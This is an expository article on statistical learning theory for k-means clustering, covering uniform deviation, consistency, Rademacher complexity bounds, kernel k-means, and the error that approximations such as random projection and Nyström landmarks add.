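# Uniform convergence for clustering: what a sample guarantees about k-means and related objectives

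## Clustering as a problem of learning from a sample

Clustering divides a set of data points into groups whose members lie close together. In k-means, the best-known form, the user fixes a number k and looks for k points, called centres, that minimise the average squared distance from a data point to its nearest centre. Each data point is grouped with its nearest centre, so the centres determine the groups, and a k-means clustering can be defined as a set C of k points in d-dimensional space.

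People who cluster data usually care about more than the data at hand. A retailer who sorts ten thousand customers into eight types wants the types to fit next year's customers as well. MacQueen (1967), in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, introduced the name k-means for a process that partitions a population based on a sample, and hoped to find a law of large numbers for it. Uniform convergence theory provides such laws by bounding the gap between a clustering's objective value on the sample and its value on the population, for all candidate clusterings at once.

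Engineers studied the k-means minimization problem before it had that name. It arose in quantization, the replacement of a continuous signal by one of finitely many values, whose history Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, trace to 1948. In pulse-code modulation, an early method of digital transmission, the sender measures a voltage at regular moments and transmits only the label of the interval containing it, and the receiver substitutes a fixed representative voltage for that interval. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, work first presented in 1957, asked which intervals and representatives minimize the mean squared error. Lloyd found that each representative must be the centre of mass of its interval and that each boundary must lie midway between neighbouring representatives. Alternately imposing these two conditions never raises the error, and the same procedure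 applied to data points is what most people now mean by the k-means algorithm. For a Gaussian signal of unit power, the smallest error is 0.3634 with two values and 0.1175 with four. Lloyd assumed that the distribution of the signal was known; Linde, Buzo and Gray (1980), in *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*, allowed a long training sequence of data to be used instead. Bock (2008), in *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis*, describes earlier uses of the same criterion outside engineering, by Dalenius in 1950 to choose strata for a survey and by Steinhaus in 1956 to divide a solid body. Much of the theory still uses the engineers' terms, in which centres are code points, a set of centres is a codebook and the objective is distortion.

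### Population risk and empirical risk

Let P be an unknown probability distribution on d-dimensional space, and let X_1, …, X_n be n independent draws from it. The user sees only these draws. P may describe a source that produces data indefinitely, such as a signal, or it may be the uniform distribution over a large finite data set. In the finite case, the question is how well one can cluster the whole data set using a random sample from it. *A framework for statistical clustering with constant time approximation algorithms* (Ben-David, 2007) treats both this case and the general one.

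The population risk of a set of centres C is its expected cost on a new draw X from P:

R(C) = E min over c in C of ‖X − c‖².

The empirical risk is the average cost on the n points of the sample:

R_n(C) = (1/n) · Σ_i min over c in C of ‖X_i − c‖².

Only R_n is open to calculation, while R is what matters. The natural course is to minimize the one in the hope of nearly minimizing the other. Bartlett, Linder and Lugosi (1998), in *The Minimax Distortion Redundancy in Empirical Quantizer Design*, call this the principle of empirical error minimization and observe that most design algorithms for quantizers try, in one way or another, to carry it out. Write Ĉ for an empirical risk minimizer, a set of k centres with the lowest possible empirical risk, and C_opt for a set of k centres with the lowest possible population risk. The excess risk is

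R(Ĉ) − R(C_opt),

the price of having worked from a sample instead of from P itself. It cannot be negative, since no k centres do better on the population than C_opt.

### A distribution on four points

Suppose P puts mass 1/4 on each of the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, and let k = 2. The best centres are 0.5 and 10.5. Every point is then at distance 0.5 from its nearest centre, so the population risk is 0.5² = 0.25.

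Suppose four draws are 0, 0, 10 and 11. The empirical risk minimizer puts one centre at 0 and the other at 10.5. The squared distance to the nearest centre is 0 for both zeros and 0.25 for each of the other two points, so the empirical risk is 0.5/4 = 0.125. On the population, the squared distances are 0 at the point 0, 1 at the point 1, and 0.25 at each of 10 and 11, so the true risk is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The lowest population risk that any two centres can achieve is 0.25, so the excess risk is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. A user who reported the empirical risk would report half the lowest achievable risk and a third of the clustering's true risk.

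| Centres | Empirical risk R_n | Population risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10.5 (the minimizer Ĉ) | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 and 10.5 (the optimum) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 10.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| both at 11 | 60.75 | 55.5 |

The empirical risk of Ĉ is too low because the minimization fitted the centres to the same four points used to compute it. The pair 1 and 10.5 has the same population risk as the pair 0 and 10.5, but its empirical risk is five times as high because this sample happens to contain no 1.

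Seven in eight samples contain points from both ends of the line, and among those the lowest empirical risk averages exactly 0.125, so this sample is not an unlucky one. In the remaining eighth, all four draws fall at one end. If they include both values there, say 0 and 1, the minimizer has a centre at each, which gives an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of 45.25.

That the bias always runs in this direction follows from a short argument which Linder (2000), in *On the Training Distortion of Vector Quantizers*, sets out. By its definition Ĉ has an empirical risk no higher than that of C_opt. The centres C_opt do not depend on the sample, so their empirical risk is on average equal to their population risk. Hence, averaging over samples,

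E R_n(Ĉ) ≤ R(C_opt) ≤ E R(Ĉ).

On average, the clustering that minimises empirical risk has an empirical risk below the optimal population risk and a population risk above it. For k = 1, where the single centre is the sample mean, Linder gives the expected empirical risk as exactly (1 − 1/n) times the optimum and the expected population risk as (1 + 1/n) times the optimum. For larger k, no such formula covers all distributions.

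### Why one law of large numbers is not enough

Someone who fixes the centres before seeing any data has an easy problem. The costs of the n sample points are then n independent random numbers, each with mean R(C), and by the law of large numbers their average R_n(C) tends to R(C). Ben-David also gives a finite version. If the cost of a point always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, yields

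Pr( |R_n(C) − R(C)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,060 points, the empirical risk is within 0.05 of the population risk with probability 99 per cent. This calculation does not depend on the number of centres or the dimension.

None of this applies to Ĉ, which depends on all the draws. Because its centres are fitted to the sample, the losses at the sample points are no longer independent, and their mean is no longer R(Ĉ). In the extreme case k = n, one can put a centre on every sample point, which makes the empirical risk zero for any distribution, although the population risk stays positive if P is continuous.

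Ben-David locates the difficulty in the order of the quantifiers. Hoeffding's inequality shows that for each clustering, most samples are representative, but a user who picks the clustering after seeing the sample needs most samples to be representative for all clusterings at once. The rare samples that give a misleading cost for one clustering differ from those that do so for another, and minimizing empirical risk favours clusterings whose cost the sample underestimates.

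For a finite list of clusterings, the problem is easy to fix. With t candidates, the probability that at least one has a misleading empirical risk is at most t times the bound above, so a million candidates raise the sample size in the example only from 1,060 to about 3,820. The worst gap between empirical and true risk over the list scales as the square root of (log t)/n, as *On Generalization Bounds for Projective Clustering* (Bucarelli, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) notes. But centres can sit anywhere in a continuum, so t is infinite and summing the failure probabilities no longer gives a useful bound. Most of the technical work in this field goes into getting round that obstacle.

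### Uniform deviation and the factor of two

The quantity to control is the uniform deviation, the largest gap between empirical and population risk over all candidate clusterings:

Δ_n = sup over C of |R_n(C) − R(C)|.

(The supremum, sup, is the largest value, or the least upper bound where no largest value exists.) Once Δ_n is small, the excess risk is small too, for a reason that takes three lines:

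R(Ĉ) − R(C_opt)

= [R(Ĉ) − R_n(Ĉ)] + [R_n(Ĉ) − R_n(C_opt)] + [R_n(C_opt) − R(C_opt)]

≤ Δ_n + 0 + Δ_n = 2Δ_n.

Each outer bracket is the gap between the two risks for a single clustering, so it is at most Δ_n. The middle bracket is at most zero because Ĉ minimizes the empirical risk. A sample can mislead by overstating the risk of the best clustering or understating the risk of a poor one, and a small uniform deviation keeps both errors small. In the four-point example the brackets are 0.25, −0.125 and 0, which add up to the excess risk of 0.125.

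The candidate centres must be bounded, however. In that example the sample contains 0 twice and 1 not at all, so the gap for any C is a quarter of the difference between the cost of C at 0 and its cost at 1. If both centres are at c, this difference is 2c − 1, which grows without bound as c increases. To avoid this, Linder, Lugosi and Zeger (1994), in *Rates of Convergence in the Source Coding Theorem, in Empirical Quantizer Design*, prove the factor-two inequality for data inside a ball and take the supremum only over centres in the same ball. This still allows the optimal centres, because each is the mean of the points it serves, and a mean of points in a ball lies in the ball.

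Even so, the inequality can be very loose. In the example, with centres confined to the interval from 0 to 11, the uniform deviation is 5.25, reached when both centres are at 11. The inequality therefore guarantees an excess risk of at most 10.5, while the actual excess risk is 0.125. The gap arises because the supremum is over all clusterings, including very poor ones that have high costs and correspondingly large errors and that no minimization would select. The sharper results on the speed of convergence come largely from considering only clusterings that are already nearly optimal.

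The factor of two is unnecessary when bounding the expected excess risk. C_opt does not depend on the sample, so the last bracket averages to zero, and the expected excess risk is at most the expected supremum of R(C) − R_n(C), without the absolute value. Linder uses the same supremum to bound how far the empirical risk of Ĉ falls below the optimal risk. A bound on this supremum therefore limits both errors in the four-point example, where the empirical risk is too low and the chosen centres are worse than optimal.

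The uniform approach is useful in practice because it does not depend on how the centres were found. For every candidate C, R(C) is at most R_n(C) + Δ_n. If an algorithm stops at centres whose empirical risk is η above the minimum, the middle bracket is at most η and the excess risk at most 2Δ_n + η. This matters because hardly anyone computes Ĉ. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does so efficiently on every input, and the alternating method converges only to a local minimum, as *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (Malik, Kargin and Hassibi, 2026) notes when it presents k-means as empirical risk minimization.

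MacQueen gave an example of such a failure. It puts equal mass on the corners of a rectangle slightly longer than it is wide, say 2.2 by 2, with k = 2. The best centres are the midpoints of the short sides, with a risk of 1. MacQueen's procedure, which takes the points one at a time and moves the nearest mean a little towards each, has a positive probability of settling at the midpoints of the long sides, where the risk is 1.21. On a large sample, the measured risk of these centres would also be about 1.21, so it would accurately predict their risk on new points. The excess η = 0.21 is a failure of optimization that more data would not fix. Algorithms with a proven bound on this failure come up again under clustering from a random sample.

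### Consistency, speed and the position of the centres

The question of whether k-means works on a sample can mean several things. One is whether the excess risk tends to zero as n grows, which is called consistency. Another is how fast it does so, since the rate determines how much data a given accuracy requires. A third is whether the centres themselves converge, so that a second sample would give nearly the same centres as the first.

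MacQueen came part of the way on consistency. For bounded data with a density, MacQueen proved that the population risk of the centres in the one-at-a-time procedure converges, but only to the risk of some arrangement in which each centre is the mean of its own cluster. Such an arrangement need not be optimal, as the rectangle shows. The classical theorem for true minimizers is due to Pollard (1981), in *Strong Consistency of K-Means Clustering*. In the form that Klochkov, Kroshnin and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Robust k-means Clustering for Distributions with Two Moments*, give it, the theorem reads as follows. If E‖X‖² is finite, then for every k,

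R(Ĉ) − R(C_opt) → 0 with probability one as n → ∞.

The condition is that P has a finite variance, which holds for all bounded distributions and all Gaussian ones. This is close to the weakest condition possible, since without it the expected squared distance to any set of centres is infinite and R(C) has no finite value to compare. The same condition guarantees that an optimal set of centres exists, though it may not be unique. The problem can be redefined for distributions with a finite mean and infinite variance, but Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy (2025) proved in *Consistency and Inconsistency in k-Means Clustering* that the centres computed from a sample may then fail to converge as the sample grows.

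Jaffe (2022), in *Strong Consistency for a Class of Adaptive Clustering Procedures*, describes Pollard's argument as combining a uniform law of large numbers with a recursion from k centres to k − 1. The uniform law needs candidate centres from a bounded region, but the data may be unbounded, so the recursion is used to show first that the centres stay in such a region. If one centre diverged to infinity, the other k − 1 would have to cover almost the whole population. The best k − 1 centres have a strictly higher objective value than the best k, as long as P has at least k distinct points, so such an arrangement would eventually stop being the minimizer.

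Pollard's paper gives conditions under which the set of k means itself converges. Convergence of the centres is a stronger property than a vanishing excess risk, because nearby sets of centres have nearly equal risks, but sets with equal risks can lie far apart. MacQueen illustrated this with the uniform distribution on a disc and k = 2. The two best centres lie opposite each other at a fixed distance from the middle, and by symmetry they can lie on any diameter. MacQueen could not rule out that the two means would keep drifting slowly around the disc even as their risk converged.

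The remedy is to require convergence to the collection of optimal solutions rather than to one of them. Jaffe measures the distance between two sets of centres by the Hausdorff distance, the smallest r such that every centre in either set is within r of a centre in the other. For distributions in d-dimensional space with finite variance and infinitely many possible values, the distance from Ĉ to the nearest optimal set tends to zero with probability one, uniformly over all the minimizers that a sample may have. Jaffe's proof avoids the recursion. It shows that the collection of optimal solutions is, in a suitable sense, a continuous function of the distribution, and then uses the convergence of the sample, taken as a distribution with mass 1/n on each point, to P. The same proof covers k-median, where the cost is the distance rather than its square and a finite mean is enough.

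By Jaffe's theorem, the centres converge to the optimal set when that set is unique. If several sets are optimal, two analysts with large independent samples may report quite different groups, and both results may have nearly the lowest possible risk.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that consistency alone does not determine how many points to collect. Klochkov and colleagues add that the theorem concerns one distribution held fixed while n grows. For a fixed n, there can still be distributions with modest variance on which a sample of that size is likely to be misleading. The four-point example shows how this can happen. If most of the mass is moved to one end, a sample of moderate size will often contain no points from the other. Choosing a sample size for a desired accuracy requires a bound on Δ_n at finite n that shows explicitly how it depends on k, d and the spread of the data.

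## Rademacher complexity of the k-means loss

Bounding the uniform deviation requires handling infinitely many candidate clusterings and an unknown distribution P. Rademacher complexity removes P from the calculation by attaching a random sign to each sample point. The remaining calculation depends only on the sample points, and for k-means on bounded data it takes only a few lines.

Write ℓ_C(x) for the loss of the centres C at x, the squared distance from x to its nearest centre. Let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the loss is

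Rad_n = E_σ sup over C of (1/n) · Σ_i σ_i ℓ_C(X_i),

where the expectation is over the signs only and the sample stays fixed. Averaging over samples as well gives the Rademacher complexity, Rad = E Rad_n. These are the definitions in Lauer (2019), in *Risk Bounds for Learning Multiple Components with Permutation-Invariant Losses*. Some other papers leave out the factor 1/n.

The Rademacher complexity measures how well the available clusterings can fit pure noise. It is zero for a single fixed clustering, because the signs average out, and becomes positive when C can depend on the signs. The best C places centres on points with sign −1, where a low loss increases the sum, and away from points with sign +1. This works almost perfectly on scattered points if there are as many centres as negative signs. It hardly works with ten centres and ten thousand points, because any cluster then contains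 about as many positive signs as negative ones.

Computing the Rademacher complexity exactly is infeasible for large samples. When all the signs are −1, finding the supremum is the k-means problem itself, which is NP-hard. The theory therefore relies on upper bounds that can be derived by hand.

### From random signs to the uniform deviation

The link to the uniform deviation is a step called symmetrization. Imagine a second sample X′_1, …, X′_n from P, independent of the first. The population risk of C equals its expected average loss on the second sample, so the expected supremum of R(C) − R_n(C) is at most

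E sup over C of (1/n) · Σ_i [ℓ_C(X′_i) − ℓ_C(X_i)].

Swapping X_i with X′_i reverses the i-th difference but leaves the joint distribution of the two samples as it was. Multiplying each difference by a random sign σ_i therefore does not change the expectation. The supremum of the signed sum is at most one supremum for the second sample plus one for the first, and each of these has expectation Rad. Hence

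E sup over C of [R(C) − R_n(C)] ≤ 2 Rad.

The expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer Ĉ is at most the left-hand side, so it is at most 2 Rad too.

A user has one sample and wants a statement that holds for most samples, not only on average. This follows from the bounded-differences inequality: if changing any one of n independent inputs changes a function by at most b, the function exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nb²)). Replacing one sample point changes R_n(C) by at most M/n for every C, where M is the largest possible loss, and so changes the supremum by at most M/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every C then satisfies

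R(C) ≤ R_n(C) + 2 Rad + M · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

In a ball of radius 1, two points are at most 2 apart, so M = 4. For 10,000 points and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.06. Lauer also gives a version that depends only on the observed sample. It replaces Rad with Rad_n, and the last term becomes 3M · √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.20 in the same example.

Both versions apply to whatever centres an algorithm returns, so Lauer prefers them to more refined tools that give faster rates for the exact minimizer.

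### One centre in the unit ball

Suppose that the data and the centres lie in the unit ball of a Hilbert space, a space with an inner product ⟨x, c⟩ and a length ‖x‖ that may have infinitely many dimensions. Expanding the square gives

ℓ_C(x) = ‖x‖² + min over j of ( ‖c_j‖² − 2⟨x, c_j⟩ ).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for all centres, so its contribution to the Rademacher complexity, Σ_i σ_i ‖X_i‖², can be taken out of the supremum. This sum has mean zero, so dropping the term leaves the complexity unchanged. The remaining loss is a minimum of k functions, each affine in x.

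For k = 1 there is no minimum to deal with. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of Σ_i σ_i X_i with a centre of length at most 1 is at most ‖Σ_i σ_i X_i‖. This gives

n · Rad_n ≤ 2 · E‖Σ_i σ_i X_i‖ + E|Σ_i σ_i|.

The squared length of Σ_i σ_i X_i is the sum of the squares ‖X_i‖² and cross terms with factors σ_i σ_j, which average to zero because the signs are independent. The mean squared length is therefore Σ_i ‖X_i‖² ≤ n, so the mean length is at most √n. The second expectation is also at most √n, which gives Rad_n ≤ 3/√n.

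Even in this simplest case, the method's bound on the expected excess risk is very loose. With 10,000 points it is 0.06, whereas Linder's exact formula for a single centre gives an excess equal to the optimal risk divided by n, which here is at most 0.0001. But for two or more centres, some bounded distributions have an excess risk of order 1/√n.

### From one centre to k

The minimum over k centres is what makes the loss awkward. A contraction inequality removes it. In its basic form, such an inequality concerns a function h of one variable that is L-Lipschitz, meaning that h(u) and h(v) differ by at most L times the distance from u to v. Applying h to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. The minimum takes k numbers rather than one, so k-means needs a version for vectors, and Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*,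 supplied it. If h is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and each f in the class has components f_1, …, f_k, then

E sup over f of Σ_i σ_i h(f(X_i)) ≤ √2 · L · E sup over f of Σ_i Σ_j σ_ij f_j(X_i).

On the right, h has gone and every component has its own independent sign at every point, nk signs in all.

The proof replaces the signs one at a time. Averaging over a single sign σ_i gives half the supremum, over pairs f and g, of an expression containing the difference h(f(X_i)) − h(g(X_i)). The Lipschitz property bounds this difference by L times the length of the vector f(X_i) − g(X_i). Khintchine's inequality bounds the length of any vector v by √2 times the mean of |Σ_j σ_ij v_j|, where the σ_ij are k new signs. After n replacements, h no longer appears. Maurer notes that earlier proofs used Gaussian variables and a much harder theorem, Slepian's inequality.

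For k-means, h is the minimum of k numbers and f_j(x) = ‖c_j‖² − 2⟨x, c_j⟩. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the minimum changes by at most ε, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. The right-hand side splits into k separate problems with one centre each, and each contributes at most 3√n. Dividing by n gives

Rad_n ≤ 3√2 · k/√n.

For k = 10, the complexity is at most 0.42 with 10,000 points and 0.042 with 1,000,000. Symmetrization doubles these bounds, so the expected excess risk is at most 0.85 and 0.085 respectively. A trivial clustering with a single centre at the origin has risk at most 1, because every point of the unit ball lies within distance 1 of the origin, so a guarantee of 0.85 is barely better. The bound on the excess risk falls below 1 only when n exceeds 72k², which is 7,200 points for ten centres and 720,000 for a hundred.

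Maurer also shows that a more natural inequality, which keeps a single sign per point and has the length of the vector Σ_i σ_i f(X_i) on the right-hand side, is false. For k-means, that length is at most √k times the largest component, so the inequality would have immediately given a bound proportional to √k.

A bound proportional to k/√n was by then eight years old. Biau, Devroye and Lugosi (2008), in *On the Performance of Clustering in Hilbert Spaces*, had obtained it by induction on the number of centres. Their argument needs only the basic contraction inequality, because the minimum of two numbers is

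min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2,

and the absolute value is a 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. The complexity of the minimum is therefore at most half the sum of the two complexities, plus half the complexity of the difference, which is again at most their sum. Altogether the minimum of two functions costs no more than the two functions separately. Adding one centre at a time gives k times the complexity of a single centre, or 3k/√n.

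For k-means, the older argument therefore gives a bound smaller than Maurer's by a factor of √2. In the example with 10,000 points, it bounds the complexity by 0.30 instead of 0.42. Maurer's inequality is more general because it applies to any Lipschitz loss, including those of classifiers with many categories, where no such identity is available.

Le Gouic and Paris (2018), in *A notion of stability for k-means clustering*, state the 2008 result with its constant: for data in a ball of radius L, the expected excess risk is at most 12kL²/√n. The 12 comes from doubling the complexity twice, once for symmetrization and once to cover the gaps between empirical and true risk at both Ĉ and the best centres C_opt. The gap at C_opt has mean zero, so the second doubling is unnecessary and the bound can be reduced to 6kL²/√n.

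Making the bound hold with high probability increases it only slightly. Klochkov and colleagues state an excess risk of order L² · √((k² + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ. For ten centres, k² is 100, while log(1/δ) is about 14 even when δ is one in a million.

### Why the dimension drops out

The dimension d does not appear in these calculations. The data entered only through the length of the signed sum Σ_i σ_i X_i. This sum is the end point of a random walk whose i-th step is either X_i or −X_i. If the steps have length 1, the walk ends at a distance of about √n from its start, whether it moves on a line or in a space of infinitely many dimensions. The walk has more directions to go in when d is large, but a single centre can align with only one of them, the direction of the end point.

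Bounds that count the possible positions of a centre depend on the dimension d, because the number of points needed to approximate every point of a d-dimensional ball grows exponentially with d. Bartlett and colleagues used this approach to obtain an excess risk of order √(kd/n). Ignoring constants, this is smaller than the Rademacher bound of k/√n when d is smaller than k. Counting positions therefore gives the better bound for a thousand colours in a three-dimensional colour space, while the Rademacher bound is better for ten clusters of text or gene expression data with thousands of coordinates.

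The bounds can still depend on the dimension through the radius of the data. If the data fill a ball of radius T, the loss and all these bounds are multiplied by T². For points with d coordinates between −1 and 1, T² can be as large as d. The risk of a single centre at the origin can then also be as large as d, so the guarantee is the same in every dimension relative to the scale of the data.

In the calculation for one centre, the first term depends on the average squared length of the sample points rather than the largest, although the final formula doesn't show this. If most of the points lie near the origin and a few lie at the edge of the ball, the term shrinks from 2/√n to 2/√n times the square root of the average squared length. Klochkov and colleagues keep this dependence and bound the length of the centres separately, which lets them treat unbounded data.

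### Replacing k by its square root

Biau and colleagues regarded the factor k as a product of their proof and did not know whether √(k/n) was possible. Maurer's inequality gives reason to suspect some slack, because it uses only the fact that the minimum of a vector's k coordinates is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. The minimum is also 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, and this is a stronger property. If all k coordinates shift by ε, the minimum moves by ε, while the vector moves by ε in the maximum norm and by ε√k in the Euclidean norm.

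Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, proved a contraction inequality that does. For a function h that is L-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, they bound the complexity of the composed class by

C · L · √k · (largest worst-case complexity of a single component) · (logarithm of order n)^(3/2 + δ),

where δ can be any positive number and the constant C depends on it. A single centre has complexity at most 3/√n, so for k-means the result is of order √(k/n), up to logarithms.

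The proof uses nets, finite sets of functions that approximate every function in a class. Choosing one function from a net for each of the k centres gives a net for the k-centre loss. The combined net is as accurate as the single nets, because changing each of k values by at most ε changes their minimum by at most ε. Its size is the k-th power of the size of a single net, so its logarithm is k times as large. The bound on the Rademacher complexity grows with the square root of this logarithm, so the factor of k becomes √k. The remaining steps translate the size of a single net back into the complexity of a single component, and they produce most of the logarithmic factor.

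Maurer's bound uses the complexity of each component on the sample at hand, whereas Foster and Rakhlin's uses the worst-case complexity, which is the highest on any sample of n points. Foster and Rakhlin show by an example that a bound cannot have both the sample's own complexity and the factor √k. Take k orthogonal unit vectors and repeat each of them n/k times. Let the j-th component be the j-th coordinate of x, multiplied by a freely chosen sign, and let h be the maximum. Each component is nonzero on only n/k of the points, so its signed sum has a size of about √(n/k). The composed class can adapt to each of the k groups separately, so its signed sum is of order k · √(n/k), which is larger by a factor of order k rather than √k.

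This restriction matters little for k-means, because the single-centre complexity is at most 3/√n for every sample in the unit ball. However, it does rule out a tighter bound for samples whose points mostly lie near the origin.

Nearly the same example shows that √k is the right order for the complexity. Liu, Ding and Wang (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Clustering Risk Bounds for Kernel K-Means*, keep the repeated orthogonal vectors and let the j-th centre be either the j-th vector or its negative. A point in the j-th group has loss 0 in the first case and loss 2 in the second, because its nearest centre then belongs to another group. Each centre can be chosen separately to suit the random signs in its group, so the complexity is at least √(k/(2n)). With ten centres and 10,000 points, this bound is 0.022, so the largest possible complexity for a sample in the unit ball is between 0.022 and 0.30.

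This lower bound applies to the complexity, not to the excess risk, which is much smaller in the example. Placing the ten centres on the ten vectors gives an optimal risk of zero, and empirical risk minimization finds these centres once every vector has appeared in the sample. The complexity is high only because the class also contains centres that point the wrong way.

How much the square root helps at realistic sample sizes depends on constants, and Foster and Rakhlin do not give theirs. Appert and Catoni (2021), in *New Bounds for K-means and Information K-means*, do. For data in a ball of radius B, they bound the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer by

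16B² · log(n/k) · √(k · log k / n).

Their proof perturbs the centres with Gaussian noise at ever smaller scales and uses this noise in place of an approximating set (a net). They credit the rate √(k/n) to earlier work by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan and by Klochkov and colleagues, whose bounds have larger logarithmic factors and less explicit constants.

The table compares this bound with the linear one for the unit ball, with n = 100k² so that the linear bound stays constant.

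| Centres k | Sample size n | Linear bound, 6k/√n | Bound with √k, 16 · log(n/k) · √(k · log k / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 1 trillion | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Along this line, the √k bound is smaller than the linear bound only beyond ten thousand centres and ten billion points. For ten centres and a million points, the linear bound is 0.06 and the √k bound is 0.88. The smaller of the two is the better choice for a numerical guarantee, and for any ordinary k that is the linear bound. The √k bound is useful for judging how the sample size must grow with k. Doubling the number of centres requires a little more than twice as much data under the √k bound, and four times as much under the linear bound. Since the lower bound on the complexity has a small constant,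 the large constant in the upper bound probably reflects the proof more than the behaviour of k-means.

Lauer weakens the dependence on k in a different way, by limiting the combined size of the centres, for instance Σ_j ‖c_j‖² ≤ Λ². The loss does not depend on the order of the centres, so we can sort them by length. The j-th longest then has length at most Λ/√j, and the k single-centre complexities add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√k, which is at most 2√k. Limiting the sum of the lengths instead of the sum of their squares gives 1 + log k. This improves the bound if most centres lie near the origin. If all k centres have length close to 1, Λ must be about √k under the sum-of-squares limit, and the linear dependence returns.

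### Kernel k-means

Ordinary k-means separates two clusters by a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a ring of points from a cluster inside the ring. Kernel k-means first sends each point x to a point Φ(x) in a Hilbert space and runs k-means there. A flat boundary in that space can correspond to a curved one in the original space. Nobody has to compute Φ. The user chooses a kernel κ(x, y), a function that equals the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(y)⟩, and the squared distance from Φ(X_i) to the mean of a cluster S is

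κ(X_i, X_i) − (2/|S|) · Σ_t κ(X_i, X_t) + (1/|S|²) · Σ_t Σ_u κ(X_t, X_u),

with t and u running over the points in S. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2w²)), where the width w sets the distance at which two points count as similar.

The Hilbert space of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, which makes a bound such as √(kd/n) useless. The Rademacher bounds still apply unchanged. They need no assumption on the data, because κ(x, x) = 1, so every Φ(x) has length 1. With ten centres and a million points, the expected excess risk is at most 0.06 for any distribution.

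That figure has to be compared with the risk itself, which depends on w. If w is very small, distinct points have almost orthogonal images and, for continuous data, any moderate number of centres has a risk close to 1. The excess risk is then small only because no set of centres does much better than the origin.

Liu and colleagues applied Foster and Rakhlin's argument to kernel k-means and obtained an excess risk bound of order √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors. They present it as the first bound for this problem that is nearly optimal in both k and n. They motivate it with applications in social networks and recommendation, where k may be very large.

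Computation limits kernel k-means in practice, because the method uses the table of all values κ(X_i, X_j), which has n² entries, or a trillion for a million points. Several approximations avoid the full table, and for some of them we know how much they add to the excess risk.

### What approximations add to the risk

Biau and colleagues analysed random projection, which maps the data to m dimensions by multiplying them by a suitably scaled matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, an m of order (log n)/ε² preserves all squared distances between n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The k-means cost of a partition, with each centre at the mean of its cluster, is a weighted sum of squared distances between points in the same cluster, so the projection changes the cost of every partition by at most the same factor. In the original space,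 the best partition of the projected points therefore costs at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the optimum. The user then computes the centres as means of the original points, and the projection adds a term of order ε to the excess risk.

Simpler reductions have no such guarantee. Biau and colleagues consider keeping only the first m coordinates of each point. If all the probability sits on one point, that point is the best centre, but the truncated centre can converge to it arbitrarily slowly as m grows, because the point's coordinates can decay arbitrarily slowly. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, can also fail. Biau and colleagues give an example of four points in the plane where the first principal component merges two points that the optimal clustering separates, which strictly increases the risk.

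Random projection requires access to coordinates of Φ(x), and Biau and colleagues assume that computing a projection counts as a single operation. The Nyström method needs only the kernel. It draws m landmarks at random from the n points and restricts the centres to linear combinations of the landmarks' images under Φ. This reduces the number of kernel values needed from n² to about nm, but raises the lowest achievable empirical risk. The total error keeps the same order as long as this increase is no larger than the statistical error.

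The sufficient number of landmarks depends on the rate one wants to preserve. According to Liu and colleagues, Calandriello and Rosasco showed in 2018 that about √n landmarks preserve the rate k/√n. Liu and colleagues prove that about √(nk) landmarks preserve the better rate √(k/n), again up to logarithms. For a million points and a hundred clusters, these are about 1,000 and 10,000 landmarks. Even with 10,000 landmarks, the table shrinks from a trillion entries to ten billion.

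Liu and colleagues also state that √n landmarks are enough for the better rate if the i-th largest eigenvalue of the kernel table is at most c · i^(−α) for some α above 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues add up to n, but for a fixed c the sum of c · i^(−α) stays bounded however many terms one takes, so c must grow in proportion to n. Their argument then no longer yields √n landmarks, which makes √(nk) the safer figure for Gaussian kernels.

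Random Fourier features, a third approximation, replace Φ with an explicit map of moderate dimension. For the Gaussian kernel, one draws D random frequency vectors from a Gaussian distribution and maps x to the sine and cosine of its inner product with each of them. After scaling, the inner product of the features of x and y has expected value κ(x, y). This method does not need a kernel table. In 2020, Liu and colleagues left open whether it can match the rate √(k/n).

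Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Kernel Power K-means*, give a partial answer for a variant of the problem. Kernel power k-means replaces the minimum over the k squared distances by a power mean,

M_s(y_1, …, y_k) = ( (1/k) · Σ_j y_j^s )^(1/s),

with a negative exponent s. As s falls towards minus infinity, M_s tends to the minimum. For moderate s the objective is smoother, and an algorithm that lowers s step by step is less likely to stop at a poor local minimum. Chen and colleagues bound the excess risk, with random features, by a constant times √(k^(3 − 2/s)/n). In the limit of the ordinary minimum this is √(k³/n). At s = −1, where M_s is the harmonic mean, it is √(k⁵/n).

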